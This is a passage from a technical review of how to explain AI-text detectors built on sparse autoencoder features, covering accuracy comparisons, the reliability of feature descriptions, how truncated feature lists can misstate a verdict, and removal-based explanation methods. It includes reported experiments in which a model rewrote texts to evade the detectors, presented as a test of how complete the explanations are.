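### How accurate it is

The main training collection, COLING, has about 610,000 documents written by people and dozens of AI models. The table compares the three versions, with the filter at 0.7, to two baselines: Gemma fine-tuned as an ordinary neural detector, and a logistic regression on Gram2Vec's stylistic rates. The first three columns give the F1 score, which combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its "AI" labels that are correct. The last column gives the share of AI texts caught when the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human texts.

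| Detector | F1, familiar texts | F1, COLING test | F1, RAID collection | Caught at 5% false alarms, COLING test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram2Vec | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 33.6 |
| Neural detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 53.2 |
| SAE, base | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 | 61.3 |
| SAE, adapted | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.2 |
| SAE, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 | 49.1 |

The COLING test and RAID texts come from sources outside the training collection, although some of the domains overlap. On the COLING test, the adapted version is far ahead, while the fine-tuned version and the neural detector it came from both fail. The filter doesn't reduce the adapted version's F1 there, but it lowers the base version's from 88.9 to 80.9.

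Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on academic peer reviews, and all of them, including Gram2Vec, were almost perfect. They suspected that the data contained easy giveaways, and the feature descriptions helped to find some. One feature, which responds to double colons after bold headings, fired in 11 human reviews and 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o. Such giveaways may not carry over to other AI models. When they trained on GPT-4o's reviews and tested on Claude's, Gram2Vec had an F1 of 98.2 and the fine-tuned SAE version had 89.2.

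The comparison has no linear classifier that reads the ordinary Gemma model's activations directly, so these results don't show that SAE features are better evidence than raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) shows how much the baseline matters. Classifiers on max-pooled SAE features beat classifiers on the last token's raw activations in 19.6 percent of cases. When both kinds of classifier could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE classifiers won in only 8.7 percent of cases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that pooling alone does not explain why studies of SAE classifiers disagree, since they also differ in their models, features and classifiers. Dugan and colleagues say that the main benefit of such classifiers is interpretability, so the quality of the descriptions is crucial.

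### From the number to the text

One of the paper's examples is a note by Llama 3 about a newborn's blood tests. The logit is 2.14, and a single feature contributes +2.10 of it. Its description is "introductory phrases or filler text" that AI models use "when declining personal questions". To learn from this entry why the note looks AI-written, a reader has to rely on three links:

- **Contribution to logit.** This link is exact. With the feature at zero and everything else unchanged, the logit would be 0.04, close to a coin toss.
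- **Description to feature.** The note declines no questions. The feature fires mainly on "Please note that", so the words about filler fit and the words about personal questions don't.
- **Text to feature.** The entry does not tell the reader whether deleting "Please note that" would switch the feature off. Only rerunning Gemma and the SAE on the edited note would show this.

The descriptions fail worse in another example, a human-written summary of the reviews of a machine learning paper. One feature, described as "word article when referring to specific texts or media content", contributes −0.88. Another, described as "words ending in logist or surgeon related to medical professions", contributes −0.22. The summary doesn't contain the word "article" or mention any medical profession. Both descriptions had passed a stricter filter of 0.85.

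Descriptions that are too broad are harder for a reader to catch than descriptions that do not match the text. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. It also looks right in every explanation that lists the feature, because a feature is listed only if it fired, and this one fires only when "Tom" is in the text. The reader would be wrong only in expecting "Tom" to count as evidence in texts where it does not follow "Hello".

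To see how common this is, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the places where the features fired. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and it works better for descriptions of particular words than for descriptions like "narrative style", which no search pattern can capture.

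Descriptions can be inaccurate partly because of how researchers score them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes recall, the share of a feature's firings that the description covers, from precision, the share of matching text on which the feature fires. Scores depend mostly on recall, so broad descriptions do well even when they are inaccurate. Testing on random snippets where the feature does not fire seldom exposes the error, because few of them contain a near miss, such as "Tom" without "Hello" when the feature requires both. Dugan and colleagues suggest testing descriptions on more near misses.

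Several features can also have almost the same description. In one human-written review, four features about requests for clarity or criticism of unclear writing contribute +0.16, +0.06, +0.05 and +0.03. As with "Hong" and "Kong", the total of +0.30 is probably more informative than any of the four entries.

### Max pooling and rewording

Suppose the invented detector uses max pooling. Its strongest feature has a weight of 0.225 and fires on two tokens, at 4.0 and 3.8, so it contributes 0.225 × 4.0 = +0.9. The table shows what happens when you delete the tokens, assuming nothing else changes.

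| Deleted | Largest remaining value | Contribution | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 0.900 | |
| First token | 3.8 | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Second token | 4.0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |

Someone who tests the tokens one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. With word counts, by contrast, each occurrence of a word adds its own share to the contribution. Under max pooling, a phrase that occurs twenty times may count no more than one that occurs once.

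In practice, deleting a word can change the features on every later token, because Gemma computes each token's activations from that token and everything before it. Adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier values, so it can raise a feature's maximum but never lower it. This gives long documents more chances to reach high values.

Rewording a text without changing its meaning also changes which features fire. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared 300 English sentences with their paraphrases, using Gemma 3 27B. On average, 63 percent of the features that fired on either version fired on both. Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, and a maximum over a whole document may be more stable. The study also tested features that had descriptions naming a topic or meaning and that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase.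 These features failed to fire on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and nothing in their descriptions indicated this.

Even within one language, a feature may fail to fire on text that its description seems to cover. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts similar to the examples on which a feature fires. Many features with a clear meaning often failed to fire on the new texts, although human judges agreed that the texts were similar to the examples. On average, these failures were more common in SAEs with more features.

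Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how changes to a request affect SAE features. In all 27 SAEs, adding irrelevant context or wrapping the request in a different format changed the features more consistently and strongly than changing its punctuation or a few words.

In two linear safety classifiers, features that Mei and Ma selected for large and consistent changes contributed about twice as much to the change in the logit as the features with the largest weights. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing to the change in the logit if the feature's value does not change.

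### Testing descriptions by rewriting the text

Dugan and colleagues tested all three links together. They took 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each collection and chose up to 50 active features in each. For each feature, they gave Gemini the document and the feature's description and asked it to remove that feature while changing as little else as possible. Then they ran the detector on the edited text. If the description is right and the edit is clean, the logit should fall by the feature's contribution.

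Each version of the detector required roughly 16,000 to 40,000 rewrites. For each feature, Dugan and colleagues averaged its contribution and the actual fall in the logit over the documents. The table gives the rank correlation between these two averages and the share of features where they had the same sign.

| Texts and version | Correlation, no filter | Correlation, filter at 0.7 | Same sign, no filter | Same sign, filter at 0.7 |
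|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, base | 0.36 | 0.41 | 65.0% | 59.9% |
| General, adapted | 0.52 | 0.54 | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| General, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.62 | 68.9% | 73.2% |
| Peer reviews, base | 0.76 | 0.81 | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Peer reviews, adapted | 0.74 | 0.80 | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Peer reviews, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.80 | 93.9% | 99.1% |

The filter improves the correlation in every row, but it worsens sign agreement for the base version on both kinds of text. Among the 124 features that passed the filter in the fine-tuned peer review detector, the correlation was 0.78 for the quarter with the lowest quality scores and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest. So the quality score is somewhat informative about whether a person could act on a description.

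At its best, the method is precise. One feature in the peer review detector responds to the word "paper" and counts as evidence for a human author. Setting it to zero raises the logit by 0.22 on average, and rewriting the text without it raised the logit by 0.23, with hardly any effect on other features. But for a feature that responds to "is" and "are", zeroing raises the logit by 0.03, while rewriting raised it by 0.54. It is difficult to remove every "is" from a review without changing much else.

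Dugan and colleagues give a similar reason for the weaker results on general text. On that text, the most common features in the versions built on ordinary Gemma respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences. For example, one feature for full stops and apostrophes contributed +0.37 on average, but the rewrites barely changed it, and the logit rose by 0.12 instead of falling. In such a case, the contribution and the description may both be correct, but the experiment cannot confirm either.

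The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, for three reasons. They compare rankings, so they can be high even if the predicted sizes are badly wrong, as with "is" and "are". They also use averages over many documents, whereas a student with a flagged essay needs the explanation of one document to be right. Finally, the rewriter is a language model, so its style may push a text towards "AI" whichever feature it removes. Dugan and colleagues do not report a control in which Gemini rewrites the documents without a target feature.

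A further test used whole documents, with Gemini using the list of features to make AI texts pass as human. This test is more relevant to whether the list is complete than to whether each description is correct.

### Do the features interact?

A linear classifier cannot use combinations of features, for example by treating one as suspicious only when another is absent. If such combinations mattered, a classifier that can use them should do better, so Dugan and colleagues trained boosted trees on the same features. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees (150 here), and each tree can make the effect of one feature depend on several others.

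| Features | Texts | F1, logistic regression | F1, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram2Vec | Familiar | 77.9 | 87.1 |
| Gram2Vec | RAID | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| SAE, adapted | Familiar | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| SAE, adapted | COLING test | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| SAE, adapted | RAID | 91.7 | 91.6 |

The trees help Gram2Vec a lot on these texts but add little to the SAE features, and on the COLING test they do slightly worse. This is good evidence that the detector loses little accuracy by being linear, so there is no strong reason to replace it with something harder to explain.

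The evidence in the text need not be additive even if the feature contributions are. Gemma combines the words before the SAE processes its activations, so a single feature may represent "Tom" after "Hello". The interactions that Gram2Vec's classifier has to learn may be inside the SAE features, where the list of contributions does not show them.

### The classifier and the language model beneath it

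A contribution describes the linear classifier on top, often called the head, not the language model. Dugan and colleagues present the fine-tuned version as a way to convert a neural detector into a readable one, but they trained a new head on the SAE features. Its explanations apply to the new detector, and similar accuracy does not show that the original detector classified texts on the same basis.

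The SAE's reconstruction also loses some information. On general text, it misses 3 to 5 percent of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations. For the ordinary Gemma model, the figure is 11 to 15 percent, even after the SAEs were trained further. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, developed a way to check whether such losses matter. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the language model, and use the result to put an upper limit on the original model's expected prediction error. In Llama 3 8B, this worked much better at later layers than at earlier ones. The loss doesn't affect the head's arithmetic, because the head takes the features as input, not the reconstruction.

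To find out what a feature does in the language model, you have to change it there and see what happens. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences from film reviews. They trained a linear classifier on 32,768 SAE features to predict whether a sentence was positive, and it was 76 percent accurate. Then they changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured whether the model became more likely to continue with "wonderful" than with "awful".

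Across 116 features, the size of the average SHAP value had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect on GPT-2. For direction, the correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the classifier's plain weights. But the average SHAP values were unlikely to predict direction well, because SHAP measures each feature relative to its average in a set of reference sentences, and the test sentences were a random sample from the same collection. The average SHAP values should therefore be close to zero, with their signs mostly due to chance.

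Xie and Al-Moubayed's results for single sentences are a better guide. Among the highly ranked features that were active in a sentence, SHAP contributions correlated only weakly with the effect, averaging 0.20 for its size and 0.14 for its direction, although SHAP is exact for the linear classifier itself. SHAP values were better at identifying the features that changed when the researchers added a positive or negative clause (0.79, where 0.5 is chance) than when they deleted a positive or negative word (0.52).

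A classifier can be accurate and still mislead readers about the language model. Guo and colleagues give a simple example in which two internal quantities are always equal, but the model's output depends only on the second. A linear classifier that reads the first will predict the output perfectly, with a weight of 1, even though changing that quantity does not affect the output. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that data on how features and outputs vary together cannot, without further assumptions, determine the effect of changing a feature.

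In the four language models tested, the typical effect of a small change to a feature with one of the largest weights was less than 1 percent of what its weight implied. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each activation, were nearly exact for small changes, but most failed for very large ones.

Even a direct measurement may hold only for the texts tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the effect of changing a model's activations varied with the wording of the prompt and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended.

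## Does showing only the top features misrepresent the decision?

It can, even when every number shown is correct. In the invented detector, the five largest contributions all count towards "AI". A reader who adds them to the bias gets −1.0 + 3.1 = +2.1, which is a probability of 0.89 that AI wrote the essay. But the detector's verdict is "human", and its probability for "AI" is only 0.18, because the sixty small contributions not shown add up to −3.6.

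### When the remainder reverses the verdict

Truncation divides the logit into three parts:

z = b + S + R

Here b is the bias, S is the sum of the contributions on the list, and R is the remainder, the sum of all the others. The most a reader can work out from the list is b + S. This gives the wrong verdict if R has the opposite sign and is larger in size, as −3.6 is compared with +2.1. (For a threshold other than a probability of 0.5, first subtract the threshold's logit from b + S.)

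If the list contains the largest contributions, no missing contribution can be larger than the smallest one on the list. If that smallest contribution has size c, m missing features can add up to at most m × c. When this limit is below the size of b + S, the missing features cannot reverse the verdict. In the detector the limit is 60 × 0.4 = 24, so a reader cannot rule out a reversal from the list. To reverse the verdict, the missing features only had to average a little more than 0.035 each towards "human", less than a tenth of the smallest contribution on the list.

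The combined effect of the small contributions depends as much on their signs as on their number. The sixty contributions of 0.06 add up to 3.6 because they all have the same sign. If their signs were random, their sum would typically have a magnitude of about 0.06 × √60 = 0.46, too little to change the verdict. Small contributions in text are quite likely to share a sign because stylistic features are correlated. Someone who writes informally tends to use contractions, dashes and short sentences together, and each may add a little evidence for the same class.

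Adding features to a list does not always bring the total closer to the true value. The table adds the film review's features one at a time, largest first.

| Features on the list | Latest addition | Logit from list and bias | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative words, −10.00 | −9.90 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | Positive words, +7.50 | −2.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Length, +2.93 | +0.53 | 0.63 |
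| 4 | Pronouns, +1.50 | +2.03 | 0.88 |
| 5 | "No", −1.20 | +0.83 | 0.70 |

The review looks negative if the list shows two features but positive if it shows three. Adding a fourth moves the list's total further from the true logit. In the invented detector, a list sorted by size would have to include 41 of the 65 features before its total fell below zero.

### Which features should the list contain?

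A display can show the features that are largest in absolute size, those that most support the verdict, or the strongest few from each side. For the invented detector, these three rules give very different lists.

| Features shown | Sum shown | Logit with bias | Probability of "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest by absolute size | +3.1 | +2.1 | 0.89 |
| Five that most support "human" | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
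| Five from each side | +2.8 | +1.8 | 0.86 |
| All 65 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The list of supporting features comes closest to the true probability only because the evidence it leaves out, 3.1 for "AI" and 3.3 for "human", happens to nearly cancel. The same rule does badly on the film review. The three features that support "positive" and the bias add up to a logit of 12.03, which is near certainty, but the classifier's actual probability is 0.70. A reader of such a list can't tell an easy decision from a close one, because the list omits all the opposing evidence.

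Showing the top features on both sides reveals the conflict, but it still gives the wrong verdict for the invented detector, because five contributions of −0.06 are too few to represent all sixty. This rule works best when both sides have a few strong features, and worst when one side has many weak ones instead.

That second pattern also occurs in a real detector. Dugan and colleagues print several explanations that list up to seven features from each side, plus the number and total of the rest. One is for the base version's decision on a human-written forum post about why shops prefer cash.

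| | Towards "AI" | Towards "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Seven listed features | +0.44 | −1.00 |
| All others | +0.22 (12 features) | −0.89 (31 features) |

The bias of +0.66 and the fourteen listed features add up to a logit of +0.10, which would narrowly classify the document as "AI". The full logit is −0.58, a 0.36 probability of "AI", so the classifier correctly labels it "human". The 31 missing features on the human side contribute only −0.03 each on average. This is one fairly close decision, and Dugan and colleagues do not count how often such reversals occur, but it shows that a list can contain the strongest evidence on both sides for a real document and still give the wrong verdict.

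### A coverage ratio and its limits

A natural way to measure coverage is to ignore the signs and divide the amount of evidence on the list by the total amount:

coverage = (sum of the absolute contributions shown) / (sum of all absolute contributions)

The five largest features in the invented detector have a coverage of 3.1 / 6.7, or 46 percent. For the forum post, coverage is 56 percent. Figures this low might serve as a warning, but higher coverage would not guarantee the right verdict. The two largest features in the film review have 76 percent coverage and give the wrong verdict.

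Low coverage can also be harmless. Suppose thirty of the detector's small features contributed +0.06 each and the other thirty −0.06 each. Coverage would still be 46 percent, but the remainder would be zero, and the five listed features and the bias would give the exact logit. Coverage is the same in both cases because it ignores signs, which determine whether the missing contributions cancel.

Keeping the signs makes the share a worse measure. In the invented detector, the listed contributions sum to +3.1 and all the contributions sum to −0.5, so the list's share is −620 percent. The signed share can also be 100 percent when the list omits the largest contributions, as when it shows one of +3 but leaves out two of +5 and −5, which cancel.

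It is more useful to compare the missing evidence with the logit the list implies. The omitted features cannot shift the logit by more than the sum of their absolute contributions. With four features on the film review's list, that sum is 1.20 and the list gives +2.03, so the verdict cannot change. With three, the sum is 2.70 and the list gives only +0.53, so the list does not guarantee the verdict, even though the verdict is right.

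Coverage also depends on the baseline, even when the review and the classifier stay the same. If the film review is of average length and the average is the baseline, the +2.93 for length moves into the constant, which becomes 3.03. The coverage of the two largest features then rises from 76 to 87 percent. Adding these features to the constant now gives a logit of +0.53 instead of −2.40, which produces the correct verdict.

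### How concentrated is real evidence?

The average document has between 26 and 116 active features in the detectors built by Dugan and colleagues, depending on the texts, the version and the strictness of the filter. A list of ten features per side could therefore show most of the evidence in one detector but only a small part in another.

These counts are partly a design choice. Dugan and colleagues tuned the penalty on weights to get 30 to 100 active features per document, so that a person could read them all, and then chose the most accurate setting in that range. A weaker penalty would have left more features active. The counts therefore show that a good detector can work with about a hundred active features or fewer, but not that the evidence in the texts is naturally this concentrated.

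The number of features is also a poor guide to their sizes. In the note about a newborn's blood tests, one feature contributed +2.10, which together with the bias of +0.61 gives a probability of 0.94, close to the detector's actual 0.89. The evidence in a peer review by GPT-4o is spread much more evenly. The seven strongest features for "AI" contribute +1.35 together, none of them more than +0.27, and fifteen others add +0.88. The seven listed features are enough to reach the right verdict but not necessary for it, because setting them all to zero would lower the logit only from 1.55 to 0.20, which still gives "AI".

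In the whole-document test, where Gemini tried to make AI texts pass as human, each list contained the ten largest contributions on each side. The table shows how many of the texts originally classified as AI changed to "human". For comparison, it includes rewrites based only on general advice about how AI text sounds.

| Texts and version | Active features per document | General advice | One list | Up to three lists |
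|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, base | 108 | 12.6% | 28.1% | 55.1% |
| General, adapted | 101 | 11.1% | 26.9% | 52.6% |
| General, fine-tuned | 26 | 20.7% | 34.2% | 63.2% |
| Peer reviews, base | 69 | 7.8% | 16.2% | 69.1% |
| Peer reviews, adapted | 85 | 5.2% | 3.6% | 19.7% |
| Peer reviews, fine-tuned | 34 | 29.3% | 38.1% | 83.0% |

The peer review detectors in the table were trained on reviews by GPT-4o. Three others were trained on reviews by Llama, and their success rates with up to three lists were 60, 22 and 97 percent, in the same order of versions. So the lists usually changed the verdict, but only when Gemini got a new list after each failed attempt. A single list changed more than half the verdicts for only one of the nine detectors. The paper's main text reports a success rate of 60 to 100 percent for three lists, but the full results range from 20 to 97 percent.

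The clear failure is the adapted version on peer reviews, where one list did worse than general advice. Dugan and colleagues explain that its evidence is spread over about 150 features, too many for any list of ten to capture. They count fewer for the GPT-4o detector, but its 85 active features per document are still far more than a list can hold. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because the adapted version for general text has 101 active features, and up to three lists changed more than half of its verdicts. How evenly the evidence is distributed and how far a document is from the threshold must also matter.

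### Does changing the verdict prove that a list is complete?

Dugan and colleagues take the results as a sign that their lists are fairly complete, though "not definitive proof". This inference is weak even where removing the listed features changed the verdict, because a list can omit many features and still include enough to move the logit across the threshold. Suppose a document has a logit of +2, from a bias of −2 and twenty features that contribute +0.2 each. Removing eleven of the features lowers the logit to −0.2 and changes the verdict, so a list of those eleven would pass the test while omitting nine features that together contribute +1.8.

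Some evidence suggests that the rewritten texts retained signs of AI. Dugan and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. For the fine-tuned version on general text, it fell from 0.96 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Many AI texts had crossed the threshold, but as a group they still scored well above the human texts.

The gain from fresh lists also suggests that the original ten features per side left out important evidence. New lists roughly doubled the success rate on general text and quadrupled it for the base version on peer reviews. Part of that gain may have come from second attempts at features that Gemini had failed to remove, but some of it probably came from features that had been too small to make the first list.

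The test also covered only AI-written texts that the detector had caught, so it provides no evidence about lists for "human" verdicts, such as the one for the forum post. A rewrite that changed the verdict may have changed unlisted features too, so its success does not show that the listed features were responsible.

### When a few features are enough

Short lists work better when a few words largely determine the output. *LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) studies classifiers that decide whether two records, such as product listings from two shops, describe the same thing. For each record, the method estimates how much the score would change if a word were missing, or if the other record contained it too. It then lists the most useful features, five by default.

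Barlaug varied K, the number of features listed, for a small neural network that compares product records. He measured how well a simulated user could change the classifier's decision by following the list, and how far the predicted effects of random edits were from the actual effects. Neither measure changed much once K was 3 or more. With fewer features, the lists were worse at showing how to change the decision.

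This is good evidence that three to five features can be enough for records like these, but a feature can be more than one word. If single words do not have enough influence, *LEMON* joins neighboring words into groups of two, then four, and so on, until the list shows how to change the decision. Five features can therefore cover twenty words or more. Each of the two records also has its own list, so a K of 5 allows up to ten features per decision.

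The grouping makes a large difference. On record pairs that the neural network classified as a match, Barlaug scored the simulated user's success from 0 to 1. The average over thirteen data sets was 0.94 with grouping and 0.76 with single words only. On long descriptions of companies, the score was just 0.37 even with grouping. Length and repetition are both likely reasons. Barlaug points out that two records of the same song may agree on title, artist and album, so no single word has much effect on the network's score.

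The simulated user only had to change the decision, as did Gemini in the test of AI detectors. Barlaug's results therefore support short lists for readers who want to know what to edit, but they are weaker evidence that a short list contains everything that influenced the score.

### How do designers choose the length?

Researchers often just pick how many features to show. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a complex classifier with a simple linear model that is fitted near one document and uses at most K words. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, or could vary by document, but they kept it constant and left other choices to future work. Their experiments mostly used ten words, or six when people had to compare two classifiers.

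Unlike ordinary truncation, LIME chooses the K words before calculating their final weights, so there is no full list of contributions to shorten and no remainder to report. The effect of the omitted words shows up as error in the linear model's predictions or distorts the weights of the remaining words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any document, and it found over 90 percent of those features. Each explanation could also list ten features (K = 10), so it had room for every feature that mattered. The test shows that LIME can find the right words, but it doesn't show what happens when a classifier uses a hundred.

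*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier studies that set k, the number of top features, to 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 or 11. Some of these choices had a reason. k was 1 or 2 in a search for specific planted cues, and 11 was based on a quarter of the average sentence length. But a fixed k can leave out a word that scores almost the same as one it includes, or include a word with hardly any effect.

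Kamp and colleagues instead let k depend on the pattern of scores in each sentence. The list includes a word if its score is higher than those of both its neighbors and above the sentence's average. Suppose six consecutive words score 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.27, and the words with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 are peaks, so k is 2. The word with the second-highest score, 0.5, is left out because the word before it scores higher.

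The idea is that neighboring words often belong to the same phrase, so one of them is enough to mark it. Kamp and colleagues tried this on a neural network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average k was 4.5 for one explanation method and 7.3 for another. People who marked the important words in the same sentences chose about four on average.

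Using the peaks also made some explanation methods agree more with one another than using a fixed k did. The gain was largest compared with a k of 1 and disappeared for k above 5. But agreement between methods doesn't show that they are faithful, and matching the number of words that people mark only makes an explanation more plausible. In a linear classifier, the contributions of 0.6 and 0.5 are separate terms in the sum, so dropping either one increases the remainder, wherever the word appears. The rule also can't be applied to features without a position in the text, such as the rate of commas.

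A list of top features can also leave out evidence against the predicted class. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, note that earlier ways of varying k do not explicitly account for negative scores. If the invented detector's 65 features were words in a row, their average contribution would be −0.008, so a word with −0.06 would be below average and could never be a peak. The list could contain only words that count towards "AI", as it does with a fixed k of 5.

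Kamp and colleagues also describe a rule that sets k to 10 percent of the text's length. Longer documents get longer lists, but the rule doesn't account for how much the omitted features contribute. None of these rules requires checking whether the listed features alone would produce the classifier's decision. For a linear classifier, that check is a single sum, and a designer could keep adding features until the list passes.

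### The case for short lists

Long lists have drawbacks too. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if every weight is available. In their example, a program predicts that a patient has flu and shows the doctor sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and a lack of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows enough about flu to judge from these three items whether the prediction makes sense.

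A short list can also be enough to expose a fault, because a single irrelevant word near the top is enough reason to distrust the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. Its explanations included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. However, a classifier may rely on a shortcut even when no such word is listed, because the shortcut may consist of many small contributions that never reach the top.

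Another argument for brevity is that people expect explanations to be selective. If you ask why a train was late, you want to hear about the broken signal that delayed it, not the speed limit, the timetable and the weight of the carriages, which also affected the arrival time. By the same reasoning, a student who asks about a verdict wants the main causes, not a table of 65 numbers.

This is a good argument for selecting causes, but the largest contributions are not always causes of the verdict. The train would have been on time with a working signal, but removing the five largest contributions would only make the essay's "human" verdict clearer. None of the sixty small features decided the verdict alone either, since you would have to remove 26 of them to change it.

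In such a case, the best short explanation may describe a group of features, for example "sixty small signs of human writing outweighed five strong signs of AI." This is shorter than a list of five features, and it accounts for the verdict. It helps most if the grouped features share something a reader would recognize, such as informal punctuation. Otherwise, the explanation is still accurate, but the student learns little about what the signs were.

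## Can a short explanation be chosen so that it still accounts for the decision?

A short explanation can sometimes account for the decision if a program looks for the smallest set of features that passes a stated test, such as "without these words, the verdict would have been different", instead of showing the k largest contributions. The test determines how long the list is. But when a decision depends on many weak features, like the invented detector's "human" verdict, the smallest set that passes may be too long to read, or may be empty.

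### Removing words until the class changes

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words in the document such that removing all of them changes the predicted class, but removing only some of them does not. They worked with data from a company that keeps advertisements off adult web pages. The explanation for a flagged page might be that the classifier would not have flagged it without the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because adult sites often open with a page asking visitors to confirm their age.

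A page with 100 different words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to try. Martens and Provost's search method, SEDC, works as follows:

1. Remove each word on its own and compute the new score. Any word that changes the class by itself is an explanation.
2. Take the combination that has moved the score furthest towards the other class, and try adding each of the remaining words to it.
3. Repeat, skipping any combination that contains an explanation already found.

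With a nonlinear classifier, this search can miss the shortest explanation. With a linear one, it simply removes words in order of their contribution to the predicted class, and the first set it finds is always as short as possible. If the k − 1 largest contributions are not enough to change the class, no other k − 1 words can be. (Here "removing" a word means setting its feature to zero, not deleting it from the text.)

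Martens and Provost tested the method on a linear classifier with a vocabulary of 73,730 words, which classified 96.2 percent of the pages correctly. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, the search found an explanation for 84 percent of the pages they tried, and the shortest explanation for each page averaged 15 words. The words varied so much from page to page that no short general list could replace them. Even the 2,000 highest-weighted words were not enough to explain half of the pages. A second test, on messages from internet newsgroups, also produced concise explanations specific to each document.

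The explanations were good at exposing faults in both the classifier and the labels. The classifier had flagged one harmless page because of the words "searches" and "airline". For some other flagged pages that people had labeled harmless, the explanation was a long list of sexual terms, which suggested that the labels were wrong.

Wrongly flagged pages needed 9.2 words on average and correctly flagged ones 15.3, probably because the wrongly flagged pages were closer to the threshold. The length of a removal explanation depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how concentrated the evidence is, so a clear-cut decision can need a longer explanation than a doubtful one. For 24 percent of the correctly flagged pages, the search found no explanation within the 30-word limit. The search always finds the shortest set for a linear classifier, so no set within that limit exists for those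 pages. In such cases, Martens and Provost suggest showing the best partial set and telling the reader that there is too much evidence for a short explanation.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) use a weaker requirement in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*. Their method, FRED, looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the score by a chosen fraction, 15 percent by default. It estimates the effect of removal from about 3,000 copies of the document, in which each word has an even chance of being replaced. They proved that when the classifier is linear and uses TF-IDF values without length normalization, FRED never lists a word with a negative weight, and adds words in order of weight times inverse document frequency until the score has fallen far enough.

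FRED's order can differ from the order of total contributions, because FRED counts every occurrence of a word separately. Suppose "bonus" occurs four times and adds 0.3 each time, while "winner" occurs once and adds 0.5. SEDC removes "bonus" first, because its total contribution is 1.2, but FRED starts with "winner". The proof shows that FRED behaves sensibly on a classifier whose workings are known. But a 15 percent drop is a weak test of whether a list accounts for a decision, because a score of 0.90 only has to fall to 0.765, which usually leaves the decision unchanged.

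### Why "human" is hard to explain by removal

Overturning the invented detector's "human" verdict takes the removal of 26 small features, so the verdict has no short removal explanation.

"Human" is also the detector's default class, which it assigns when a document has no active features. Martens and Provost designed their method mainly for the other class. They argue that a document often gets the default verdict just because it lacked enough evidence for anything else, and that listing the words to remove would then tell the reader little.

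Removing words is more useful when a default verdict is wrong. The web page classifier missed 46 adult pages, and the search found an explanation for every one. For example, the classifier would have labeled one page as adult without the words "watch" and "bikini". A developer can then see which words outweighed the adult content and may need different weights.

### Features that guarantee the verdict

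A removal explanation identifies the features without which the verdict would change. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the verdict, whatever values the other features take. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) studies these sets for linear classifiers whose features are present or absent.

They give an example with five features, whose weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1. The classifier outputs "yes" if the weights of the features present add up to at least 5. In the input to be explained, features 1, 4 and 5 are present, so the total is 6 and the output is "yes". The table shows how likely the output is to stay the same if you fix some features and toss a coin to decide whether each of the others is present.

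| Features fixed | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1 |

Features 1, 3 and 4 are therefore a sufficient reason. Feature 3 is absent, so it contributes zero, but its absence matters because its presence would lower the total by 3. In a text classifier, a sufficient reason may have to include words that do not appear in the document.

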